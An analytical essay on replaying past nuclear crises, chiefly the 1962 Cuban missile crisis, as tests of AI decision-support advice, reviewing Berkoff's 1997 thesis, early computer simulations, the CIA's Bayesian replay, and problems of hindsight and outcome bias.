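# Replaying the Cuban missile crisis and other past crises as tests of AI advice

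## What a crisis replay is and which crises are used

In a crisis replay, analysts give an adviser only the information available at a given date in a past crisis and ask what it would have recommended. People who study AI use these replays to judge whether a leader in an emergency should listen to a machine. The usual starting point is the Cuban missile crisis. The replay begins on 16 October 1962, after an American U-2 spy plane has photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba. The AI is given everything Washington holds, including the photographs, agents' reports, cables and war plans, and President John F. Kennedy asks it what to do.

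Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, puts the American arsenal in October 1962 at about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet one at about 3,000. The United States could have launched about 3,000 of its weapons in a first salvo, and the Soviet Union about 250. Kennedy had limited his options in September by saying that he would not allow such weapons in Cuba. "Last month I should have said we don't care," he told ExComm, the group of advisers he convened for the crisis. Having said the opposite, he thought that doing nothing would now make things more dangerous, which an AI adviser would have missed if it had treated doing nothing as free of risk.

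The AI's answer also depends on four choices someone makes beforehand: the adviser, the records from the time, the list of available actions, and the standard for judging the advice.

### The four parts of a replay

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish automated defences, which could start a war by acting on their own, from decision-support systems, which supply predictions or recommendations but leave the final decision to humans. A data-driven adviser is a decision-support system that derives its assessments from past data, statistical rules or a trained model.

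Two imagined advisers for 1962 show how much that still leaves open. Berkoff (1997), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, imagined a program that would profile the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, simulate his replies and challenge Kennedy's first instincts. Berkoff concluded that it would have steered Kennedy towards a less confrontational response. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes a machine trained on the military doctrine of the day, with the power to decide as well as advise. Its "cautious" course is to destroy the missiles before they could become operational. Both authors wrote the machine's advice themselves, without running a program, and most of their disagreement comes from how they described the machine.

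The advice also depends on the question. An AI asked which plan would destroy the most missiles will compare bombing plans, but it may not consider them at all if asked how to get the missiles out of Cuba without a war.

The record of the time is everything that the decision-makers' own side had collected by the moment of decision, including reports that had not reached them. A machine probably has its best chance of beating a tired human staff by using those unread reports, but it cannot use information that nobody collected. In September 1962 a small group of senior officials stopped the regular U-2 flights over the middle of Cuba because they thought the risk of losing a plane was too high. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, puts the gap at five weeks, just when the missiles were arriving. For those weeks the record has only distant, slanted photographs taken from the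 edge of the island, which did not show the missiles.

A hidden fact is something that was true during the crisis, was missing from the record of the time, and came out later. Hidden facts are hard to keep out of a replay because knowledge of later events, called hindsight leakage, can enter through the author, the wording of the question, or the model's training data.

A crisis replay can also limit players to a fixed list of actions. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a 2023 war game in which experienced national security officials handled a crisis between invented countries. They picked three responses from a menu of 24, six each for diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. CSIS, which ran the game, used a fixed menu so that it could compare the results statistically, but this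 meant players could not choose anything that wasn't on the menu. The deal that ended the Cuban crisis, for example, included a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. If a replay offers only an air strike, an invasion and a blockade, even a good adviser cannot recommend that deal.

Some lists of moves are much coarser. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), which tests language models on a simplified Cuban crisis, sorts moves into types such as escalation, signalling and de-escalation. It counts Kennedy's naval blockade as escalation. An air strike would presumably get the same label, although ExComm's arguments in the first week were mostly about which of the two to choose.

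The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* describes a small crisis replay from 2026. The researcher Alex de Waal asked Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to write a memo from the National Security Advisor to the president, using public material dated 26 February 2026 or earlier. The only action it was asked to assess was joining Israel in an attack on Iran that would open with the killing of the Supreme Leader. In about four minutes, Claude produced a memo that gave a rapid collapse of the Iranian government a 10–15% chance, a prolonged regional war 40–50%, and a stalemate that strengthened the hardliners 35–45%. It also warned that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to become clear.

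De Waal checked that every source Claude used predated the cut-off, and all of them did. That check doesn't cover the question, which he wrote after the attack. The question already specified the partner and the opening move, and it told Claude to cover retaliation. Someone writing on 26 February might have asked something quite different. De Waal also invites readers to draw their own conclusions but gives no standard for judging a memo, so they could reach almost any conclusion.

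### Two yardsticks

We can judge advice by whether it would have led to a good outcome or by whether it was sound given the evidence available at the time. These two judgments can differ.

Suppose a doctor recommends an operation. Without it, 20 in every 100 patients like this one die within a year. With it, 2 do. The patient agrees, and dies on the operating table. The outcome was terrible and the advice was still right. (It works the other way round too: a drunk driver who gets home safely did not make a good decision.)

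People are bad at judging a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles, told them how each had turned out, and asked how good the thinking behind it was. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker. Even so, when two medical decisions differed only in whether the treatment worked, almost half of them rated the successful one as better. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, found the effect again in a preregistered replication of the first experiment.

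A replay of the Cuban missile crisis should judge an AI's advice by whether it was sound given what American officials could have known at the time. Knowing that the world survived can lead evaluators to mark Kennedy's choices as correct and any AI that disagrees as dangerous. Outcomes are also hard to use because nobody bombed the missile sites, so scoring an AI that recommends bombing them requires an estimate of what would have followed. Hidden facts can change that estimate enormously, but they should not change the verdict on whether the advice was sound. It would be unfair to mark an AI down for ignoring weapons that no American knew about, though it could fairly be marked down for sounding certain about an island that its own side had photographed so patchily.

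Some recent experiments use neither yardstick and instead score resemblance to history. In *From Script to Stage* (2025), language models play the American and Soviet governments, and are scored on how closely their moves match the real ones and whether the crisis ends the same way. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* reports 60 runs of its simplified game. The opening moves matched history in only about half of the runs, yet 93% of all paths ended in de-escalation. Such scores measure how well a program imitates October 1962, but they are a poor test of advice because a program that found a better option than the blockade would lose points for it.

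### The four crises

The Cuban missile crisis began on the morning of 16 October 1962, when Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. ExComm considered an air strike first and then moved towards a naval blockade, which Kennedy announced on television on 22 October. On 27 October a Soviet battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba, killing the pilot, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to take the American missiles out of Turkey. According to Morgan, Soviet forces on the island also had warheads for tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons meant for use against forces in or near a battle. Washington learned of these warheads only in 1992.

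**The Middle East, October 1973.** Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. Berkoff recounts that the CIA still called war unlikely the day before. On the night of 24 to 25 October, after Moscow hinted that it might send troops on its own, Washington raised its forces to DEFCON 3, on a scale of military readiness that runs from 5 (normal) to 1 (war). Memoirs later made clear that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had gone to war to restore his country's self-respect and break a diplomatic deadlock, without expecting to defeat Israel.

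In the **Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983**, warning sensors indicated that five American intercontinental missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reasoned that a real attack would be far larger and did not recommend retaliation. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

During Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, troops practised preparing for a nuclear attack by loading dummy warheads onto aircraft. According to Brookings, Soviet commanders responded by readying systems with real warheads, and Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, advised his superiors not to respond in the same way. Evidence of how seriously some in Moscow took the exercise emerged only afterwards, and historians still argue over it.

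The four cases differ a good deal in pace. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) lists short decision times and high stress among the key features of a nuclear crisis. Kennedy had thirteen days, while Petrov had perhaps twenty minutes. A machine whose only advantage was reading faster might therefore have done far more good or far more harm in Petrov's case than in Kennedy's.

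The crises also differ in who could act. Predelegation is authority given in advance to a field commander to use nuclear weapons without a new order. Governments consider it because an attack might cut a commander off from the capital. The decision a replay ought to examine may then belong to an officer who never speaks to the president's adviser, human or machine. The same concern applies to the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo near Cuba. An officer may also act against orders, which is different from predelegation. Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to fire on U-2s, but on 27 October 1962 a deputy commander in Cuba authorised firing on one.

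### Why people go back to these cases

Tests of AI advice replay past crises mostly because nothing better is available. As Singer (2026) points out in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, there is no training data for fighting nuclear wars. The only nuclear attacks in history, in August 1945, were on a country that had no nuclear weapons. Evidence about how leaders and their advisers behave close to a nuclear war therefore has to come from crises that stopped short of one. The Cuban missile crisis has become the standard example in arguments about AI. CSIS opens its study by asking what that crisis would look like "at machine speed". Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* reports on a journal paper that uses the crisis to argue that AI should complement human judgement, not replace it.

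The other reason for using these crises is that they are well documented. Dobbs (2008), in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the crisis the best-documented case of a president making decisions at a time of supreme danger, with forty-three hours of recordings of Kennedy and his advisers. Berkoff chose 1962 and 1973 partly because the records were good, and *From Script to Stage* gives rich data and a clear timeline as reasons for choosing Cuba. This is sensible, but it means that researchers picked these crises for their records, not because they are typical. The records also have large gaps. Dobbs estimated in 2008 that the public could see less than half of the American records on Cuba, and most of Kennedy's private talks with his brother Robert went unrecorded. So "everything Washington held" is always a reconstruction, and researchers have far fewer records to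 work from for the two crises of 1983.

The scarcity of past cases also causes problems for an AI's own forecasts, through base rates. A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. If 3 out of 1,000 large troop exercises turned into attacks, the base rate is 0.3%, and a sensible forecaster starts from that number before considering what is special about the current exercise. CSIS argues that because wars are so rare, an algorithm that learns from past patterns would tend to treat war as unlikely. That might calm a leader who is about to overreact to a false alarm, but it could also falsely reassure one who is about to be attacked. There has never been a nuclear war between nuclear powers, but the risk is still above zero, and it is hard to know how far [a handful of survived crises](#) can narrow it down.

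False alarms can lull an adviser into discounting a real threat, as happened in the autumn of 1973. By Berkoff's account, the Egyptian build-up at the Suez Canal was the third of its kind in two years, and the earlier ones had come to nothing. An adviser relying on that pattern alone would have judged war unlikely, as the CIA did.

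## Early computer replays, 1970 to 1997

Researchers simulated the Cuban missile crisis on computers decades before language models existed. Robert Smith published a simulation of Kennedy's decision-making in 1970. "Counterfactuals and the Cuban Missile Crisis", published by Stuart Thorson and Donald Sylvan in 1982, used a rule-based model. (A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different.) In 1990, Soviet researchers published a simulation that drew on Kennedy's speeches. These programs took the president's place, but in a 1997 thesis Berkoff imagined a machine that Kennedy could consult.

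### Programs that imitated Kennedy

A rule-based model of a decision is a list of if-then statements. The researcher enters a description of the situation, such as how soon the missiles will be ready and how Moscow is likely to react to an attack, and the program applies the rules until it reaches an action. If the rules are good, the program should choose a blockade when given the real situation of October 1962. The researcher then changes one part of the description and runs the program again to see whether the choice changes.

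The rules can be checked against only one real decision. One set of rules might make Kennedy choose the mildest action that stops more missiles from arriving. Another might make him blockade the island if the missiles are more than a week from being ready, and bomb them otherwise. Both sets produce a blockade if the estimate is two weeks, but if it is two days, the second set produces bombing instead. Kennedy never had to act on a two-day estimate, so we can't tell from his decision which set is the better model.

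Political scientists accept this because they often have no choice. Fearon (1991) points out in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that analysts with few cases and many possible causes cannot separate the causes by comparing real cases, so they have to imagine other cases. There was only one Cuban missile crisis, and many things about it might have affected the outcome.

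The early modellers also had little evidence to work from. Berkoff notes that the Kennedy Library released transcripts of the first day's White House meetings, with parts removed, in October 1982. Smith, and almost certainly Thorson and Sylvan, had to reconstruct Kennedy's reasoning from memoirs and other published accounts. These left out, for example, a fallback Kennedy had prepared, in which the UN Secretary-General would propose removing the missiles from both Turkey and Cuba. Scholars first described it in print in the late 1980s. A model without that fallback would probably put Kennedy closer to attacking Cuba on 27 October than he was.

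Four researchers, one of them at an artificial intelligence laboratory in Moscow, turned two of Kennedy's speeches from the crisis into cognitive maps in *Interdependence in a Crisis Situation* (Sergeev, Akimov and colleagues, 1990). These maps are diagrams of what a person thinks causes what. Each arrow carries a plus or a minus. For example, a blockade reduces missile deliveries (minus), and missile deliveries reduce American security (minus). Multiplying the two minuses gives a plus, so the blockade increases American security. In a map with many arrows, a computer can work out how a change in one place affects the rest.

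The analysis found that the ratio of events Kennedy could control to events he could not fell sharply. It also found tangles in which developments hurt several American goals at once. Sergeev and colleagues called their approach "empirical cognitive modeling". They first reconstructed the historical case, then used the maps to simulate alternative American courses of action. A peaceful ending that both sides could accept depended most on whether the Americans expected the Soviet Union to be sincere and to show restraint.

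That result deserves some suspicion. Presidents give speeches to persuade people, so a map of a speech shows the reasoning that Kennedy wanted the public and Moscow to hear. In private, on 27 October, he told ExComm that trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba could be of great value, which he would not have said on television. The conclusion also reflected the politics of its time, since the Soviet researchers presented it as the beginning of "new thinking", Mikhail Gorbachev's slogan for a less hostile foreign policy. The finding may still be right, but an adviser would have struggled to use it on 16 October 1962, when Kennedy had just learned of the photographs and Soviet officials had spent weeks denying that there were any missiles.

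### Berkoff's imagined assistant

Kennedy's reaction that day was "He can't do that to me!" Berkoff, a US Army major, wanted to know whether a machine could have calmed him and caught the mistakes of the people around him. He therefore examined decisions at three levels: the leader, the small group of advisers, and the large organisations that carry out orders. Leaders rely too much on vivid memories and stereotypes. Small groups under pressure agree too quickly, which psychologists call groupthink. Large organisations follow standing procedures and protect their own interests.

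He judged decisions by whether they were "high-quality", a term he took from the political scientist Alexander George, rather than by how they turned out. In a high-quality decision, the president weighs the national interest correctly and picks the option most likely to serve it at an acceptable cost and risk.

Berkoff based the machine on a 1995 US Air Force forecast of future technology and on a week he spent at an AI conference in 1997. It would be a team of software agents that would search databases, monitor the situation, store the reasons for past decisions and share their findings. It would also simulate foreign leaders "down to the minutest detail". It would aim for an 80% solution and leave the rest to human judgement. To deal with political bias, he suggested that a bipartisan committee choose the machine's assumptions and keep them behind a "glass door" where everyone could see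 them.

He wrote the thesis partly to persuade officials to pay for such systems, which may have influenced his conclusion that the machine helps with almost everything.

### Its advice to Kennedy and Kissinger

Berkoff thinks that Kennedy decided too early that the missiles had to be removed, and that everything else followed from that decision. The machine would have simulated Kennedy's gut reaction and shown him that he was backing Khrushchev into a corner. It would have listed reasons Khrushchev might have sent the missiles, then suggested using sterner diplomacy, stating clearly what the United States intended, and exposing the Soviet secret publicly.

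Berkoff describes this as a less confrontational opening, but it overlaps a good deal with what Kennedy did. His television address on 22 October exposed the secret and stated his demands. The main difference is that the machine's version has no blockade, and Berkoff doesn't explain why Khrushchev would have given way without one.

The advice on avoiding an accidental war is more worrying. Berkoff recounts how Kennedy chose the blockade partly to slow the crisis down, opened a back channel to the Soviet ambassador, and overruled a plan to attack the battery that had shot down the U-2. He traces this caution to the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, after which Kennedy distrusted his advisers. Berkoff classes this caution as a bias because it came from a vivid memory. He writes that the machine's "more balanced perspective" could have led Kennedy to do without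 his extensive safety mechanisms.

Counting this as an improvement is strange, because a lesson from a recent disaster looks a lot like a bias caused by one. A machine that corrected for every strong memory would have removed some of the best judgement in the White House.

The machine also gets credit for things that no adviser could have done. Berkoff says that it would surely have recommended against the U-2 flight that ended up over the Soviet Union. That plane strayed off course, so there was no plan to fly over Soviet territory for a machine to reject. It could at most have suggested grounding routine flights near Soviet airspace for a few days. (That would have been excellent advice.)

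Berkoff's machine would have recommended removing the missiles from Turkey before the crisis, but then Kennedy could not have privately offered Khrushchev their removal. If the missiles were still there in October, the machine might have found Kennedy a solution that didn't involve them.

For 1973, Berkoff concentrates on Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, who was running American policy while President Nixon was preoccupied with the Watergate scandal. Kissinger and a few colleagues ordered the DEFCON 3 alert. The machine would have offered a less provocative signal, such as alerting only some of the forces.

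Kissinger had an argument against that kind of advice. After a crisis in Jordan in 1970, he concluded that gradual escalation is often the riskiest course because it tempts the opponent to match every step. He thought it safer to do something alarming at once and end the confrontation quickly. A useful adviser would have to explain why he was wrong, or at least estimate how likely he was to be wrong, and the thesis does neither. Berkoff reports that the 1973 alert had the effect Kissinger wanted, but also that Kissinger later wondered whether alerting fewer units would have been better, which is what the machine recommended for that crisis.

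The other ruling for Kissinger concerns arms supplies to Israel. Nixon promised on 9 October to replace Israel's losses, but the American airlift did not arrive until 14 October. Historians have argued over who caused the delay. Berkoff follows an investigation by Edward Luttwak and Walter Laqueur and blames Kissinger. His machine's advice would have been to send the supplies promptly, because a desperate Israel might stop trusting the United States and act alone.

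But Kissinger did not want Israel to win decisively, because he thought another humiliation would make the Arab states refuse to negotiate. Berkoff concedes that Kissinger got the limited Israeli success he wanted. A machine's advice would therefore depend mostly on who set its goal. It would recommend speed if the goal were to keep Nixon's promise, but might well recommend delay if the goal were Kissinger's.

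### Its advice to ExComm, the Navy and the CIA

Berkoff's machine would have made ExComm more doubtful about an air strike by showing earlier that bombing might miss some of the missiles, and by warning that Soviet commanders in Cuba might fire the rest. He suggests that by combining many scraps of intelligence it might have "confirmed or predicted" that the warheads had arrived and that field commanders controlled them.

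The record of the time could not have supported that much. Washington had seen unfinished storage bunkers, and the CIA took them as a sign that the warheads had not yet arrived. Berkoff, writing in 1997, drew on works published between 1987 and 1995 for his evidence that the warheads were there and that officers could probably have fired the missiles without orders from Moscow. Who controlled which warheads is more complicated than he makes it. The machine's supposed inference therefore contains hindsight, because it comes from what Berkoff had read.

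A more modest version of the advice is still defensible. On 16 October Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, worried aloud that a local commander might launch a missile on his own initiative. He said they didn't know how the Soviet side controlled its weapons, and nobody in the transcripts pressed him on it. Kennedy told the group to assume that the warheads had arrived, and the discussion moved on. A machine could have kept reminding ExComm that McNamara's question was important and still unanswered, though it could not have answered it from photographs of half-built bunkers.

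The naval rulings hold up much better. Berkoff describes a procedure the Navy introduced for the crisis, in which American forces hunting Soviet submarines would drop four or five small explosive charges to signal a submarine to surface. Nobody could confirm that the Soviet crews had received the instructions. American aircraft carried live homing torpedoes, and local commanders had wide discretion over what counted as a hostile act. The Navy also chased three submarines that had already turned away from the blockade.

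His machine would have compared these procedures with Kennedy's wish to avoid an accidental clash. It would have recommended that the Navy stop using explosive charges as signals, stop forcing submarines to surface in front of American ships, and leave submarines alone if they were heading home. It might also have recommended that aircraft fly without live torpedoes. All the information it needed was in American government files. Nobody in Washington knew about the nuclear torpedo on B-59, but there was already good reason to use gentler procedures.

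Two problems remain. McNamara had issued the signalling procedure himself, so the president's side was not entirely uninformed. And when Kennedy asked whether they could avoid having their first exchange with a Soviet submarine, McNamara said no, because the danger to American ships was too great. A machine would have had to weigh that danger against the risk of a wider war, and it is not obvious how.

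The machine would also have needed the Navy's cooperation. Berkoff accuses Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, of controlling what the White House learned about the submarine hunt and about how far from Cuba his ships would stop Soviet vessels. Berkoff assumes that Anderson would have become more forthcoming once he knew that a machine was checking him. That may be true, but if Anderson withheld information from the Secretary of Defense, he could presumably have withheld it from a computer too.

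Berkoff's boldest claim is that the CIA would have foreseen the Arab attack of October 1973 with the machine's help. The machine would have combined hundreds of reports that meant little separately, challenged Kissinger's belief that Egypt would not start a war it could not win, and given the CIA an alternative to relying on Israeli intelligence. Kissinger would then, Berkoff says, have seen the "inevitable indicators" of an attack.

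Berkoff tries his machine only on the build-up that ended in war, and those events look inevitable in hindsight. A fair test would also include what the machine would have predicted for the two earlier build-ups at the canal. A machine that predicted war all three times would have been right in October 1973, but Kissinger might have stopped listening to it after two false alarms.

### A test the machine could not fail

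Berkoff calls his two crises "strong tests" of the hypothesis that AI improves decisions, but he tests it by naming a human weakness, stating that the machine counters it, and concluding that the decision would have been better. The machine usually counters the weakness by presenting "probabilistic analysis", but he never gives a probability. He defined the machine as something that reasons well, learns and predicts what opponents will do, so it was almost certain to succeed.

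He quotes a warning from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera without applying it to himself. Van Evera wrote that all counterfactual predictions rest on theories, so people persuaded by a counterfactual have really been persuaded by a theory. The replay rests on the theory that a machine with these abilities would help. Readers who already believe this will find the replay convincing, but it gives others no reason to change their minds.

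The older models have faults, but they also have an advantage over Berkoff's machine, whose every answer he wrote himself. Sergeev and his colleagues ran a program, which can return an answer that its author did not expect or want.

In the chapter that describes the machine, Berkoff warns that people may become so attached to an expensive system that they stop considering anything outside its output. He worries that leaders who merely receive a recommendation will not learn what they would have learned by working through the problem. He also notes that slowing a crisis down has helped in the past because it gave the other side time to think, while his machine is meant to speed things up. These are good objections, but he drops them when he gets to 1962 and 1973, where Kennedy and Kissinger always use the machine sensibly and it never gives them a confident wrong answer.

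### Faults that a simpler aid could catch

The thesis is more useful as a list of places where the process broke down. Berkoff focused mostly on how people made these decisions, and a machine would not need to be very capable to notice many of the faults he found. The right-hand column below gives a modest check for each fault, using only records from the time.

| What went wrong, by Berkoff's account | What a simple aid could have done |
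|---|---|
| ExComm heard estimates from six hours to two weeks for when the missiles would be ready, settled on two weeks, and kept that deadline after learning that some were ready already. | Mark the deadline as out of date when new intelligence arrives. |
| McNamara asked who could fire the missiles, and nobody followed it up. | Keep a list of unanswered questions. |
| ExComm left it until 27 October to discuss what to do if fighting broke out. | Ask for contingency plans in the first week. |
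| The Navy's standing procedures clashed with Kennedy's wish to go slowly. | Put the procedures next to the president's orders and point out the conflicts. |
| In 1973 Kissinger's group chose a worldwide alert in about an hour and expected to keep it quiet for a few days. | List everyone who would notice a worldwide alert. |
| The CIA took its view of Egypt largely from Israeli intelligence. | Show which reports trace back to the same source. |

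A careful secretary with a notebook could have done some of this, but a machine would not get tired in the second week and could read every naval procedure in addition to the minutes. These checks are much easier to test than Berkoff's assistant. Researchers could give a program the documents from a particular day and count how many of the faults it finds and how many false ones it reports.

Finding a fault would not necessarily have made the crisis safer, though. The two-week deadline was wrong, but it gave Kennedy's advisers time to decide against bombing. Berkoff admits that if a machine had revealed the warheads, ExComm would probably have given itself less time, and the added pressure "could have catapulted them to favor a surgical strike". He adds that the machine might instead have helped the group find a gentler option quickly, but he gives no reason to think this was likelier.

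## October 1962: would a machine have advised the air strike?

In September 1962, American officials had to judge whether the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and in October they had to decide whether to bomb the missiles they had found. A machine could have been wrong on either question, for different reasons.

### The September estimate

On 19 September the American intelligence agencies issued Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, their agreed judgement of why the Soviet Union was sending so many weapons to Cuba. According to the text in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), the analysts thought Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They saw that the Soviet Union would gain a considerable military advantage from putting missiles in Cuba, but they thought a submarine base was more likely,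 and they called either step "incompatible with Soviet practice to date".

Sherman Kent ran the office that produced the estimate. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) explained that the analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they looked at how Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier crises, which was cautiously. They also assumed that Moscow knew how furious the American public was about Castro. Putting missiles in Cuba therefore looked like a blunder, and Kent wrote that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake."

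A machine that relied on precedent would probably have made the same error, perhaps with more confidence. The CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick later pointed out in *A Theorem for Prediction* that the Soviet Union had never shipped strategic missiles to any foreign country, so the base rate was zero. Agents and refugees had also made more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba before 1962, and aerial photography had confirmed none of them. A program trained on those reports would have learned that such reports are wrong, a reasonable lesson from 200 examples but one that was about to stop being true.

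Faster reading wouldn't have helped much by 19 September either. After the crisis, the CIA's inspector general reviewed more than a thousand reports from human observers, covering six months, and found eight that could be related to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of the eight should have made analysts stop and reconsider, but none of those two or three had arrived when the agencies issued the estimate.

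The best-known dissenter was John McCone, the director of the CIA. On 20 September, in a message the State Department published as *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*, he asked his staff to think again about the missiles. He argued that a base in Cuba would give Moscow a strong trading position in other disputes, so the Soviets "might take an unexpected risk" to get one. McCone had no secret source, but he considered what the missiles would be worth to Khrushchev, whereas Kent's analysts looked at what Khrushchev had done before.

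McCone was right about one case, which is not enough to show that a machine should reason like him. An adviser who always looks for what an enemy might gain will predict many attacks that never come. Kent objected that leaders either stop listening to worst-case estimates or panic.

Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, an article for the CIA's own journal, found no sign that anyone had tested the assumption that Moscow understood how angry Americans were. Khrushchev had in fact calculated that Washington would not dare to act once the missiles were ready to fire. A machine could at least have flagged that the whole forecast rested on this untested assumption, even if it couldn't have determined whether the assumption was true.

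### The CIA's own replay

In the summer of 1967 the CIA ran a replay of this estimate, using Bayes' theorem, a rule for changing a probability when new evidence arrives. In the form that Zlotnick used, it reads:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Suppose the odds are 10 to 1 against missiles being on their way, and a report comes in that is twice as likely if they are than if they aren't. The odds fall to 5 to 1 against, and these become the prior odds for the next report.

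Some reports are false, so the analysts also rated the reliability of evidence from 0 to 1. If a report might be pure invention, they raised its likelihood ratio to the power of that rating. One report quoted a well-informed Cuban, Che Guevara by one account, who compared NATO's bases to a belt around the Soviet Union and said that in September Cuba would be its buckle. The analysts judged such hints 1.5 times as likely if missiles were coming and rated their reliability at 0.5, which gives 1.5 to the power 0.5, or about 1.22. Signs of friction between Castro and Moscow pointed the other way, with a ratio of 1 to 1.2 and a reliability of 0.8, which gives about 0.86. Multiplied together, the two raise the odds of missiles by only about 6%.

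The replay started in January 1962 with odds of 10 to 1 against missiles in Cuba, a probability of about 9%. By mid-September the odds were 3 to 1 against, or 25%, and by the end of the first week of October they were even.

Zlotnick took this as support for the September estimate, since missiles were still the less likely outcome. But the number would have been more useful than the words, because a one-in-four chance of nuclear missiles ninety miles from Florida is a strong reason to resume the U-2 flights that officials had stopped that month.

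The October figure is more striking, because the arithmetic moved the odds to even, while Kent thought that the evidence from early October should at most have softened the wording and added a sentence or two about a new uncertainty. Experiments at the University of Michigan suggest why people might lag behind the arithmetic. Students read invented intelligence reports and judged how strongly each one pointed to war. When their own judgements implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically gave odds of about 2 to 1. A machine that only multiplied their judgements of the individual reports together would have corrected this error.

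Hindsight may have influenced the replay, because everyone involved in 1967 knew how the crisis had ended when they chose the hypotheses, grouped the reports and set the ratios. Zlotnick later wrote in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that the ratios in such a replay must reflect only what analysts thought at the time. It is hard to exclude hindsight in this way, and even harder to check whether analysts have done so.

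The starting odds matter at least as much. The analysts assumed 10 to 1, and because they had to merge overlapping reports, they had little evidence to shift that figure. If they had started at 100 to 1 against, which would not have been absurd for something that had never happened, the same evidence would have given 30 to 1 against in mid-September and 10 to 1 against in October, and nobody would have been alarmed. Zlotnick's remedy was to run the calculation several times with different figures and see whether the answer still held.

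He also found mistakes that a more automatic system would make. Kennedy publicly warned Moscow several times in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba. Presidents are more likely to give such warnings when missiles really are coming, so a mechanical program would treat each warning as evidence of missiles, even though Kennedy meant the warnings to make missiles less likely. Analysts doubted refugees who described missiles because they doubted that Khrushchev would send any, and they could then cite the lack of credible reports as a reason to go on doubting it. A program that learned from those analysts' ratings how reliable the refugees were would also repeat their circular reasoning.

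### From air strike to blockade, 16 to 22 October

The photographs of 14 October established that there were missiles, but opinion on what to do about them changed considerably in six days. The table mostly follows the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*. For the opening positions, it also draws on the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* and University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. The launcher count for 19 October comes from *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19*.

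| Date | What officials had learned | Where the argument stood |
|---|---|---|
| 16–17 October | There are medium-range missiles west of Havana. | Kennedy is certain that at least the known missiles must be taken out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, favour an attack. A few diplomats argue for talks or a blockade. |
| 18 October | Some missiles can already fire. | Kennedy and his advisers begin to explore a blockade, partly because allies would dislike a strike. |
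| 19 October | Analysts count 28 launchers. | Most of the group calls a blockade promising. The Joint Chiefs still want a strike. |
| 20 October | Sixteen missiles could fire about 18 hours after an order. | The advisers split. Kennedy says he is ready to go ahead with a blockade. |
| 21 October | Officials know the sites of 36 launchers, out of about 40. | Kennedy hears the case for a strike again, and has the bombers ready in case the blockade fails. |

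The minutes of the National Security Council (1962) for 20 October show that General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to bomb, as did the other chiefs and McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser. Taylor argued that this was the last chance, because the Soviets would soon camouflage the missiles. McNamara led the argument for a blockade followed by negotiation, and he was already prepared to give up American missiles in Turkey and Italy. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, and several others also wanted to begin with a blockade.

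Some advisers didn't fit either camp. Robert Kennedy, the Attorney General, listed McCone among the supporters of the strike plan, but McCone then said he opposed a strike and wanted a blockade with a 72-hour ultimatum. Kennedy wanted a blockade first and bombing later if work on the missiles continued. A machine that had to label each adviser "strike" or "blockade" would have missed much of what they said.

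The facts were also less certain than they appear in a table. On 20 October officials heard that sixteen missiles could be fired with about eighteen hours' notice. The next day the CIA estimated that eight to twelve could be fired, with two and a half to four hours' notice. A machine could have immediately flagged the change and the need to choose which figure to plan on.

### What "90%" meant

The best-known estimate from these meetings is that an air strike would destroy at most 90% of the known missiles. According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), Taylor, an Army general, told Kennedy on 21 October that 90% was "the best we can offer you", though people often describe the figure as a warning from the Air Force. General Walter Sweeney, whose Air Force pilots would have flown the mission, agreed that the strike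 would probably miss some. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21* confirm that Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, gave the Joint Chiefs the same figure that afternoon.

McCone was at the same meeting with Kennedy and recorded something different. He wrote in *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* (McCone, 1962) that Taylor and McNamara could not promise that a strike would destroy every missile and "indicated a 90 per cent probability". That reads like a 90% chance of destroying them all, which is a very different prospect for a president from destroying 90% of them.

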